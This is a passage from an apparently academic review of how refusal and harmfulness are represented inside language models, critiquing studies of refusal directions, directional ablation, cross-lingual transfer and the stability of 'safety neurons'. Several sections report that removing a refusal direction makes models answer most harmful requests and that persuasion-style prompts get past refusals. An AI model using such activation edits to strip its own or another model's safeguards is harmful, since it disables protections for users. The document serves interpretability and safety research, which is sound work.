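Suppose that harm adds (1, 2) to the activations of plain prompts and (1, −2) to those of role-play prompts. If a researcher puts equal numbers of both styles in each of the harmful and harmless sets, the style term cancels and the resulting direction is $d = (1, 0)$. This direction keeps only what the two styles share, and omits the larger part of how the model represents harm in each. Discarding style-specific components is right when they come from a spurious cue, but here they are part of the concept, and an invariance penalty would encourage discarding them anyway.

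To tell the two situations apart, Karlekar and colleagues propose swapping the residuals, so that CARE classifies plain prompts with the adversarial residual and adversarial prompts with the plain one. If accuracy stays the same, the residuals carried no information about the concept, but if it collapses, the concept differs between the two environments. They tested this on artificial data, made by planting a known concept and using real GPT-2 activations as noise. Swapping barely changed accuracy when the concept was the same in both environments and lowered it greatly when the concept differed.

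In the artificial data, when the concept was the same in every environment and the environment was only a misleading cue, the difference in means scored 83.5% after the link between cue and concept was reversed. Logistic regression and one version of CARE with its residuals scored 99.7%. When each environment had its own direction for the concept, the difference in means fell to 30.3% and logistic regression to 54.1%, but that version of CARE still scored 96.4%.

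For refusal, the evidence is mixed. When the link was reversed on Gemma, adding the residual lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 43.4%, as it would if the residual mostly encoded the misleading style. When steering Qwen at layer 15, adding the residual improved the ratio from 2.76 to 0.76, which could mean that the model represents refusal partly differently in plain and adversarial prompts. However, the combined intervention pushes along two perpendicular directions at full strength, so the total push is about 1.4 times as large, which may explain some of the improvement.

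## Does one refusal direction cover every kind of refusal?

Even when researchers match the harmful and harmless prompts in a contrast set for style, the model usually refuses only the harmful ones. A direction computed from such a set could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

### Harmful or refused?

Models also answer some harmful prompts and refuse some benign ones, so there are four kinds of prompt.

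| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | HR, such as a refused request for a phishing email | HA, such as a disguised version that gets an answer |
| Benign prompt | BR, such as a refused question about killing a Python process | BA, such as a request for a recipe |

Suppose harm adds a vector $c$ to the activation, and whatever makes the model refuse adds $q$. The differences between the cells' average activations are then

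$$HR - BA = c + q, \quad HA - BA = c, \quad BR - BA = q, \quad HR - HA = q.$$

The usual contrast, HR − BA, gives the sum $c + q$ but can't separate $c$ from $q$. Arditi and colleagues also filtered most HA and BR prompts out of the data they used to choose their direction.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four kinds of prompt with chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They read activations at the last token of the user's text and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. At each position, they located the HR and BA clusters and checked which cluster the other prompts were closer to.

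At the end of the user's text, prompts grouped by whether they were harmful. Harmful prompts that the model answered were closer to the cluster of harmful prompts it refused, and benign prompts that it refused were closer to the cluster of benign prompts it answered. At the end of the template, prompts grouped instead by whether the model refused them.

Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. They report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This alone is weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts in the model, because activations at different tokens may differ for other reasons.

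Steering gives better evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates couldn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed the request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

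However, the result for the refusal direction is ambiguous because this direction promotes words like "No". When the request was harmful, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". It could therefore have kept the answer at "No" for the cake even if the model had come to see the cake as dangerous. The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. Using neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would reduce this ambiguity.

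The harmfulness signal also seems to carry over to disguised requests. On Qwen2, a classifier based on it caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. Other researchers have since built on the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two so that attacks can't easily suppress refusal.

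### Which benign refusals?

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the four cells in Gemma-2-9B. They read activations at a template token just before the reply, where the previous study's results suggest that activations would group by refusal.

Across 100 random draws of 32 HR and 32 BA prompts from a pool of almost 20,000, the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool. Directions from BR and BA prompts had an average cosine of only 0.10 with that whole-pool direction.

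This is hard to reconcile with grouping by refusal. With a cosine of 0.10, the average BR prompt could be closer to the HR mean than to the BA mean only if it were more than five times as far from the BA mean as the HR mean is.

The conflict may come from which benign prompts the models refused. When Joad and colleagues used 23 refused benign prompts from XSTest, the BR − BA direction had a cosine of 0.53 with the usual contrast but little in common with the BR − BA direction from the large pool (cosine 0.15). XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words, so the model may refuse them because it mistakes them for harmful, which would bring them closer to the HR prompts. This explanation is tentative because there were only 23 prompts.

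The same data can be used to test the assumption that refusal adds the same vector $q$ to every prompt. If it did, HR − HA and BR − BA would be the same direction. Their cosine was 0.28, whereas noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.8, judging by the reported split-half agreement. Refusing a harmful request therefore seems to be represented differently in the model from refusing a benign one. But the prompts were grouped by whether the model refused them, so refused and answered prompts may also differ in wording or topic.

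### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline harmless requests, such as one to transcribe an audio file they can't hear. Joad and colleagues built 11 contrast sets ("splits") from four benchmarks. Six cover safety and content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests. The last, from XSTest, covers excessive refusal. They extracted each refusal direction from 32 prompts on each side of the contrast.

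The 55 cosines between these directions in Gemma ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with an average of 0.55. Directions for safety and content policy, including XSTest, averaged 0.71 with each other, and the four non-safety directions averaged 0.64. The average between the two groups was 0.42. The differences are much larger than sampling noise, since redrawing prompts within a category gave average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

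The source of the prompts also affects these numbers. Ten of the directions use benign prompts from the same WildGuardMix pool. This keeps the benign prompts from causing differences between the ten, but it also makes the directions more alike, as with Noël's directions that shared a framing. Nine of the ten use refused prompts from another dataset, so they also reflect whatever distinguishes that dataset from WildGuardMix. All four non-safety directions use refused prompts from the CoCoNot benchmark, and their average cosine with the safety directions depends on the source of the safety directions' prompts.

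| Source of the safety direction's refused prompts | Source of its benign prompts | Average cosine with the four non-safety directions |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |
| SorryBench, four directions | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |

The cosine is highest when both arms come from the same datasets as the non-safety directions, and lowest when the two arms of the safety direction share a dataset. The datasets can account for part of the similarity even though, as Joad and colleagues point out, the directions do not cluster by dataset. CoCoNot's safety direction groups with the other safety directions. The table doesn't isolate the effect of shared datasets, because the safety prompts in the four benchmarks may also differ in kind.

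### Is the difference just topic?

A direction for hate speech and one for unanswerable questions could differ simply because their prompts cover different topics. To check, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of every prompt without telling it which split the prompt came from. They sorted the labels into 18 topics. The largest, violence and weapons, made up 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 splits, and technology and health each appeared in ten.

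A prompt's topic alone therefore can't identify which split it came from. But two splits can contain the same topics in very different proportions, and those proportions affect a difference in means. A stronger test would compare the directions within one topic, or after weighting the topics equally.

For their second check, the researchers had a language model rewrite the 32 refused prompts in a split to keep the same topics but draw a different kind of refusal. They rebuilt the direction using the rewritten prompts, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful prompts, and counted the replies that gave the intended reason for refusing.

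| Change to the prompts | Intended reason, unsteered | Intended reason, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Safety to capability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety to missing information | 14 | 11 |
| Safety to unsupported medium | 6 | 5 |
| Missing information to safety | 26 | 33 |
| Capability to safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported medium to safety | 26 | 30 |

Only the first change had a large effect. The last three each added four to seven replies out of 50, which could be noise. However, these comparisons are with the unsteered model, and a comparison with the model steered along the original direction would be more informative. If a direction from the original incomplete requests produced far fewer than 26 safety refusals, as it might have, the rewriting had a larger effect than the table suggests. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions primarily track the reason for refusing. The first row supports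 this, but the evidence as a whole is too mixed to justify "primarily".

### Steering with all eleven

The 11 vectors point in different directions, but they had very similar effects when added to Gemma's activations. Joad and colleagues tested them on 200 prompts, 50 from each of the four cells. With each vector added, the model refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the benign ones.

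At this strength, Gemma refuses nearly everything, so any direction that causes refusal would look the same. The directions differ more under weaker steering. Five directions reached a 98% refusal rate on harmful prompts at one of the tested strengths. At that point, Gemma also refused 65% of benign prompts with the hate speech direction, 66% with crime, 71% with unanswerable requests, 82% with unqualified advice and 88% with incomplete requests.

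This comparison is rough because refusal rates near 100% barely change as the strength increases. These runs may also have used a different mix of prompts, since their benign refusal rates at the weakest strength are 20% to 29%, well below the 50% at which the test set should start. Still, the results suggest that the directions have similar but not identical trade-offs.

The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the models gave for refusing. Steering Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person made it cite its own limits in every refusal, even when the request was plainly criminal. Steering it along the direction for incomplete requests mostly made it reply that it didn't understand. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama-3-8B, the first direction most often led to refusals that cited safety (48%).

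### Removing one direction

Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it to refuse. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety-derived direction from Gemma, Gemma still refused 0% to 15% of the safety-related prompts it had refused before, but 34% to 45% of the non-safety ones. Llama and Qwen still refused 11% to 49% of the non-safety prompts. But the researchers chose all these prompts based on Gemma's refusals, so Llama and Qwen may have answered some of them even without a direction removed.

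They take this as evidence that non-safety refusals involve additional components. But some of the remaining refusals may not need any refusal mechanism. Removing a direction can't supply a missing document or let a text model hear a recording, so asking for clarification or admitting the limitation may still be the most sensible reply. The automatic judge labelled some such replies as refusals, although human annotators disagreed about them.

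The next table compares directions from different prompts. It gives the percentage of previously refused prompts across all 11 kinds that each model stopped refusing.

| Prompts used to find the direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split, range over all 11 | 0.0–14.1 | 14.1–39.8 | 0.9–91.8 |
| WildGuardMix split | 1.8 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| Another selection from WildGuardMix | 75.8 | 60.5 | 87.1 |
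| Equal numbers from all 11 splits, average of five draws | 45.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

The two WildGuardMix rows are the most striking because both directions came from 32 refused and 32 answered prompts from the same dataset, yet one removed most refusals and the other removed few. The researchers chose prompts for the split according to the model's own behaviour, but used the dataset's refusal labels for the other selection. It isn't clear why this would matter so much. But the result shows that a direction can be stable when researchers redraw prompts by one rule and still have a different effect from a direction found by another rule.

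Mixing the splits helped on Gemma, where the mixtures removed 45.8% of refusals on average, well above the best single split. On the other two models, the best single split did better than the average mixture. The choice of prompts also mattered. On Qwen, the five draws used the same splits and the same benign prompts but removed between 16.8% and 63.8% of refusals.

Joad and colleagues report higher figures of 81.1%, 69.5% and 87.1% for the mixed direction in their main results. Each figure matches the best of several general-purpose selections for that model in their appendix, and Qwen's 87.1% comes from WildGuardMix alone. A direction from a mixed pool can therefore affect many kinds of refusal, but it doesn't do so reliably.

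### One control, several mechanisms or a cone

Joad and colleagues argue that the different directions all act on one shared control, which sets how readily the model refuses, and that the rest of each direction affects the style of the refusal. Simple geometry shows how this could fit both the steering and the removal results. Let $k$ be the control, with length 1, and let $d$ be another direction of length 1 whose cosine with $k$ is $\rho$. Adding $\alpha d$ moves the activation by $\alpha\rho$ along the control. Removing $d$ from an activation equal to $k$ leaves

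$$k - \rho d, \quad\text{whose component along } k \text{ is}\quad 1 - \rho^2.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.6, steering needs about 1.7 times the usual strength to have its full effect, but removing the direction leaves 64% of the control in place. A direction can therefore cause refusal when added but do little when removed, even if there is only one control for refusal.

To look for structure that the directions share, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked Gemma's features by how much more often each was active for refused harmful prompts than for answered benign ones. Of the top 1,000 features in each split, between 878 and 893 were common to all 11 splits, depending on the layer. This overlap may overstate what the splits share, because many features in a list that long could be inactive for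 both groups of prompts, and ties among them might have been broken the same way every time. The steering experiments, which used just ten features per split, are better evidence that the selected features affect refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue instead for several mechanisms. Rather than averaging activations, they used an optimisation procedure to search for directions that control refusal while changing little else. They also searched for whole regions of such directions. With perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1, an $N$-dimensional cone is the set

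$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

excluding zero. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested. Some directions sampled from the larger cones worked poorly, though, especially in smaller models.

If refusal directions form a cone, researchers using different prompts could find quite different directions that all control refusal. Two directions drawn uniformly at random from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of 0.70, and two of the cone's edges have a cosine of 0.

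Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction in early layers, a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers. They therefore defined two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that met this stricter standard and affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together reduced refusal further than removing the difference-in-means direction alone.

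This is the best evidence for more than one mechanism, but it concerns harmful requests, so it doesn't show that incomplete or unsupported requests have mechanisms of their own. The search also used the same target replies for every direction, many of them generated using the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms they found are.

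### Similar effects from different prompts

Dissimilar directions can also have similar effects in other steering experiments, such as the one with seven prompt types described earlier. However, steering was unreliable for individual items with all seven types. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that 29% to 43% of test items moved the wrong way. The experiment tested multiple-choice behaviours, so it supports the general pattern but not a claim about refusal.

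Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models mention misleading hints in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, the largest of their three models, a vector built from one type of hint worked about as well on another type as a vector built from that other type. The size of the effect depended mainly on the test questions. The share of replies that mentioned the hint rose by 26 percentage points on one dataset and 6 on another. Steering had little consistent effect in the two smaller models, so there was less of an effect to transfer.

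The strongest evidence that a refusal direction generalizes comes from tests in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the team behind *False Sense of Security*) translated Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 languages. Removing the English direction made models answer far more harmful requests in the other languages. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai also worked across languages, and models then answered about 90% or more of harmful requests.

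The experiment used translations of the same prompts, so it varied the language but kept the requests and their sources fixed. Any difference in content between AdvBench and Alpaca therefore remained. The effect on behaviour is still impressive, because the English direction worked on text with different words and often a different script.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik using Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the Belarusian direction raised the English rate to 93%, but removing the Bashkir direction raised it only to about 6%.

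When a model already answers most requests, a high rate after removal can look like successful transfer. Ivanova therefore calculated the share of the possible increase that each direction achieved,

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}.$$

The Tajik direction scored 0.00 on Tajik. The Bashkir direction scored −1.30 on Bashkir, because removing it lowered the share of harmful requests the model answered from 88% to 72%.

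A possible reason is that, since the model rarely refuses in Bashkir, most harmful prompts fall in the HA cell, and comparing them with BA gives $c$ without $q$. Wang and colleagues' method removes harmful prompts that the model seems unlikely to refuse, but in Bashkir that would leave few. Poor translations or the model's weak grasp of the language could also have contributed.

However, the model can still refuse in Bashkir. Adding the English direction reduced the share of harmful requests it answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. A direction found with English prompts can therefore control refusal in another language, even when that language's own prompts can't be used to find the direction.

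## Do different prompt sets find the same safety neurons?

Two refusal directions can point different ways and still have similar effects on a model. Different sets of safety neurons might also have similar effects, but some uses require finding particular neurons. For example, a developer who freezes the safety neurons while retraining a model may protect very little of its safety behavior if another set of prompts would have picked out different neurons.

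In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues ran four published methods on different sets of harmful prompts and measured how much the selections overlapped.

### Four methods and ten datasets

The methods work at different scales, from single weights to whole layers:

- SNIP and Wanda, two scores that count here as one method, rate individual weights. SNIP estimates how much the model's loss on refusals of harmful prompts depends on a weight, and Wanda estimates how much the layer's output depends on it. Both keep the top few per cent of each weight matrix.
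- SafeNeuron is the method described earlier that scores neurons by disabling them. For each harmful prompt it lists the top 1,000 or 2,000 neurons in each weight matrix, then keeps only those on the list for every prompt.
- NLSR trains a low-rank update, a small correction to the model's weights that consists of pairs of thin matrices. It exaggerates the correction to get an extra-safe model, simplifies the matrices and keeps the largest 20% of their entries.
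- SafeLayer looks for a run of middle layers where harmful and harmless prompts begin to separate. To find where the run ends, it scales the layers' weights and counts how many harmless but alarming questions the model then refuses.

Li and colleagues ran each of the first three methods on ten sets of harmful prompts. One was the method's original set, and the other nine were new samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of questions and answers for safety training. Each set had 128, 200 or 2,000 prompts, depending on the method. If a method also selected something on harmless Alpaca prompts, they removed it from all ten selections.

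The table gives the ten-way IoU before and after this removal. The ranges cover three or four models and, for individual weights, several cut-offs.

| Selected parts | Ten-way IoU | After removing parts that matter for harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (SNIP) | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights (Wanda) | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons (SafeNeuron) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Low-rank updates (NLSR) | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

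Wanda's overlap is high partly because its score multiplies a weight's size, which is the same for every dataset, by the typical size of that weight's input.

With SafeLayer, the layers where harmful and harmless prompts separate were about the same for all ten harmful sets. But Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published refusal counts used to locate the end of the run of layers, and different sets of alarming questions gave different layers. Since the method didn't replicate on its original questions, this variation is only weak evidence about how it generalizes to new ones.

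### Ten datasets from two sources

Nine of the ten sets were sampled from PKU-SafeRLHF, so the experiment tests resampling more than new sources. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, adding the original dataset last lowered the IoU (after removal) by 23.7%, while adding one more PKU-SafeRLHF sample last lowered it by only 3.3%. The source therefore affects which neurons are found, but so does resampling. The final IoU was 0.19, so the IoU across the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples must already have fallen to about 0.25.

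SafeNeuron's strict rule may explain much of the low overlap across all ten sets, because the selection shrinks quickly as prompts are added. If a neuron makes the list for 99.9% of harmful prompts, and prompts are independent, it has an 82% chance of being selected from one set of 200 prompts but only a 14% chance of being selected from all ten sets. The neurons common to all ten are the same ones the method would have selected from the 2,000 prompts together.

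The lowest overlap before the removal step was 0.01, for low-rank updates in Mistral-7B, even though both the new prompts and NLSR's original prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF. This may be because the same update can be written as many different pairs of thin matrices. Two training runs could then change the model in nearly the same way while their matrices' largest entries fall in different places.

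### How large a core can a low overlap hide?

Ten-way IoU is a harsh measure. Suppose that all the selections are the same size, that a share $c$ of each is a core common to all of them, and that the rest of each selection is unique to it. For $n$ selections,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{c}{c + n(1-c)}.$$

If the core makes up 80% of each selection and the other 20% is unique to that selection, two selections have an IoU of 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, but ten have an IoU of 0.8/2.8 = 0.29. The IoU falls because each new selection adds its unique neurons to the denominator, while the numerator stays the same.

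The core could also be much smaller for the same IoU. It is smallest when every other selected neuron appears in nine of the ten selections. The next table gives the range of possible core sizes for four of the IoU values that Li and colleagues report.

| Ten-way IoU | Share of each selection common to all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 64–94% |
| 0.48 | 51–90% |
| 0.28 | 30–80% |
| 0.14 | 15–62% |

More than half of each SafeNeuron selection, and possibly 90% or more, is therefore common to all ten before the harmless prompts are used. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't identify a stable region independent of the dataset. That is true by their criterion, which requires the region to be identical every time, but these numbers are also compatible with a large set of neurons that is always selected and a smaller set that varies.

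The low-rank updates in Mistral-7B cannot have such a core. Each selection contains 20% of the entries, so an IoU of 0.01 means at most about 5% of each selection is common to all ten.

### Chance overlap

Random selections overlap too. If each contains a share $p$ of all the neurons, the expected IoU is approximately

$$\frac{p}{2-p} \;\text{ for two selections, and }\; \frac{p^n}{1-(1-p)^n} \;\text{ for } n.$$

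Two random selections of half a model's neurons have an IoU of about 0.33, while two random selections of 1% have an IoU of about 0.005. An overlap of 0.33 could therefore be chance or strong agreement, and readers can't tell which unless the paper reports the size of the selections or the overlap expected by chance. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports both for neurons that respond to text from different generators. The average pairwise overlap was 0.073, which is low but about 24 times the 0.003 expected by chance.

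Other fields have standard tools for measuring how much selected sets overlap. *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (Kuncheva) proposes an index that is 0 when two selections overlap as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. *Efficient Test and Visualization of Multi-Set Intersections* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2015) gives exact probabilities for overlaps among three or more sets.

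Li and colleagues compare their overlaps with the ideal value of 1 and don't give the overlap expected by chance. For ten random selections of 20%, the formula gives about 0.0000001, so even the 0.01 in Mistral-7B is tens of thousands of times the chance value. Because the chance value for a ten-way overlap is so small, exceeding it doesn't show that the selections agree well.

Harmless prompts are a more demanding comparison, because they show how much of the overlap has anything to do with safety. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, removing the neurons that harmless prompts also select lowered the IoU from 0.58 to 0.19. Suppose that all the removed neurons came from the core, and call their share of the union $x$. Then

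$$\frac{0.58 - x}{1 - x} = 0.19, \quad\text{so}\quad x = 0.48,$$

which is 83% of the core. If some of the removed neurons came from outside the core, the harmless prompts must have removed even more of it. The same calculation gives at least 82% to 88% for the four models.

Most of the neurons that SafeNeuron finds consistently are therefore also important for ordinary prompts. This is unsurprising because the method selects neurons using only harmful prompts, and a model needs many of the same neurons to process any request. Some of them may still be necessary for refusal, since a model has to process a harmful request before refusing it. But finding the same neurons consistently doesn't show that they are specific to safety.

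### One category of harm at a time

Li and colleagues also built datasets that each contained a single category of harm. They built five for SNIP and Wanda, including drugs, cybercrime and human trafficking, and twelve for SafeNeuron. The overlap between pairs of selections varied more with these datasets than with the mixed ones.

For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar prompts tended to produce more similar selections, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. Li and colleagues suggest that SafeNeuron may depend more on patterns inside the model than on what the prompts mean. SafeNeuron's strict selection rule may also add random variation, which would weaken any correlation.

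The evidence for SNIP and Wanda is also weaker than the correlations suggest. Five datasets form only ten pairs, and each dataset appears in four of them, so the pairs aren't independent. Even when the researchers treated them as independent, the correlations for SNIP on Llama-2-7B had p-values of 0.10 to 0.13.

### Why did NeST find stable neurons?

Behrouzi and colleagues report much better agreement for NeST, which selects neurons with unusually large positive weights in a probe. They selected neurons once with harmful prompts from CatHarmfulQA and once with harmful prompts from the LLM-LAT harmful dataset, using the same benign prompts from Natural Reasoning both times. In a separate test, they changed only the random seed for training the probe. The table gives the IoU, as a percentage, for four of their ten models.

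| Model | Different harmful prompts | Different random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.7 | 69.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Average of all ten models | 90.2 | 76.8 |

The number of datasets accounts for part of the difference from SafeNeuron. Two equal-sized selections with an IoU of 0.90 share about 95% of their neurons. If ten selections all shared that same 95% and the rest of each selection were unique, their IoU would be about 0.65, only slightly above SafeNeuron's 0.48 to 0.62.

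However, NeST compares harmful prompts with benign ones, so it should leave out most neurons that respond equally to both. SafeNeuron's overlap after the removal step is therefore the fairer comparison. Under the same assumptions, a ten-way IoU of 0.14 to 0.19 corresponds to a pairwise IoU of about 0.45 to 0.54, still far below 0.90.

Using the same benign prompts both times may explain some of the remaining gap. A neuron gets a large weight if it helps separate the harmful prompts from the Natural Reasoning problems. Both harmful collections differ from these problems in topic and style as well as harm, so a neuron that responds to everyday conversational requests could be selected both times. In Noël's experiment, sharing one of the two framings raised the expected cosine between directions from about 0.27 to 0.6 or more.

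Li and colleagues also kept their harmless prompts fixed. They subtracted the same group of neurons from every selection, which removed many of the neurons that the selections shared. In NeST, by contrast, keeping the benign prompts fixed can add shared neurons.

In nine of the ten models, changing the random seed altered the selection more than changing the harmful prompts did, which is also odd. This is probably because Behrouzi and colleagues kept the seed fixed when they changed the prompts, since they describe the probing configuration as unchanged. If the final probe weights still depend on their random starting values, using the same seed would make the two selections more alike. If changing the seed and changing the prompts each reduced the overlap independently, changing both would give an average IoU of about 0.70.

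Behrouzi and colleagues conclude that NeST's neurons respond to harmfulness in general rather than to one dataset. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that replacing one set of direct harmful questions with another makes little difference if everything else stays the same. A more informative test would replace Natural Reasoning with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

### Do different neurons do the same work?

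In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, an earlier study focused on what the neurons do, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a model before and after safety training instead of comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. They ran both versions on the same text and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed. Then they had the version without safety training write replies while they continually replaced the activations of its 20,000 top-ranked neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, with those from the safety-trained version.

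The neurons came from one dataset, but replacing their activations made replies safer on four others. In the three models that had already learned to follow instructions, this produced 67% to 104% of the improvement in safety scores that full safety training gave. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no such effect.

This is good evidence that one selection of neurons keeps its effect on new prompts. Chen and colleagues also found neurons using other datasets, and similar kinds of prompt led to neurons with similar effects on behaviour. They didn't report how much these selections overlapped, so the similar effects could come from different neurons or from mostly the same ones. The overlap they did report, above 95%, was between five training runs with different random seeds, so it doesn't show whether different prompts lead to the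 same neurons.

Research on circuits has measured both overlap and effect. A circuit is a small subset of the connections between a model's components that can perform a task without the rest. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common. Different sets led to circuits with different connections, but circuits found with one set also worked on the others. In all but the smallest of five models, the connections found with most of the sets were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

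Circuits from repeated runs with the same kind of words also differed, so the search seems to pick one of many adequate circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two separate rules for the same task. The tests distinguished the circuits for those rules.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) describes a case where different circuits weren't interchangeable. The task was to work out which name completes a sentence, and Mahale varied the analysis settings as well as the prompts. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections, and knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right. This is partly unsurprising, because a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right about half the time. But knowing one circuit's correct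 answers barely helped with the larger circuits either, and those were right on up to 95% of examples. Two circuits can therefore have equal effects on average and still fail on different examples.

How the prompts vary may also matter. Makou and colleagues changed the words but not the task format. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) changed the sentence template in a test of whether GPT-2 makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. A safety mechanism could likewise vary more between a plain request and a role-play story than between two plain requests on different topics.

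### Is identity or effect the right test?

Requiring different prompt sets to find exactly the same neurons is too strict if some neurons are near-duplicates. Swapping one for another may not change the model's behaviour, but IoU counts the swap as a complete mismatch. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that give credit for swaps between similar features, and these give very different stability results from a measure that doesn't.

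The amount of overlap can still indicate how well safety neurons found in one language work in another. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), safety neurons found in Chinese or German made attacks in other languages less successful, even though the sets for different languages overlapped only partly. The German neurons overlapped more with the French and Spanish ones than the Chinese neurons did, and they also worked better in those two languages.

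The right test depends on the claim. Someone who wants to make a model safer by training a small group of neurons needs only a group that works on new prompts, even if another group would work as well. A paper that claims to have found *the* safety neurons is also claiming that other reasonable prompts would have led to the same neurons, or at least to close substitutes.

Neither test is enough to show that freezing a group of neurons will preserve safety. If several groups can produce refusals, freezing one leaves the others open to change, and further training might also change the model so that it bypasses the frozen group. Li and colleagues raise the related possibility that other neurons could take over the function of a frozen region. They also note that two teams reported that freezing preserved safety during retraining, but a third reported that it didn't stop attacks.

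Disabling each group separately could miss this kind of redundancy, because the model might keep refusing using whichever group remained. Researchers would also have to disable the groups together and compare the result with disabling the same number of random neurons. Neither study can show whether different prompt sets identify different neurons with the same function, because Li and colleagues measured overlap but didn't test behaviour, and Chen and colleagues, who did test it, didn't report the overlap between prompt sets.

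## How should a contrast set be built and varied?

In most studies so far, harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so they differed in topic, phrasing and author as well as harm. Researchers can avoid much of this confounding when they build the contrast set. The relevant practice, which psychologists call stimulus sampling, is to test a claim on many varied examples of a category instead of one or a few.

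The practice goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), he accused colleagues of a "double standard" because they chose their participants carefully but generalized to conditions outside the laboratory without justification.

### Which prompts is the claim about?

A researcher should first write down the population of prompts. For example, it could be requests that a named usage policy prohibits, written in English, one to three sentences long, and sent to a chat assistant without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). A developer who wants to monitor real traffic needs a wider population that includes long conversations, other languages and disguised requests.

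The harmless prompts need a definition too. Comparing harmful requests with everyday instructions could give a direction that responds to any sensitive subject, whereas using harmless requests on the same subjects should give one that responds to what the user wants to do. A paper could call either one "the harmfulness direction", but only the second would help a monitor distinguish a chemistry student's questions about toxins from a poisoner's.

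### Why one example per category fails

Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, criticise experiments that used one man and one woman to study the effects of gender, or one Black and one White actor to study the effects of race. They argue that such an experiment effectively has a sample size of one, however many participants it has. Clark had worried mainly about generalizing to new words, but Wells and Windschitl add that the experiment may not have measured the effect of gender at all, because the two people also differ in other ways.

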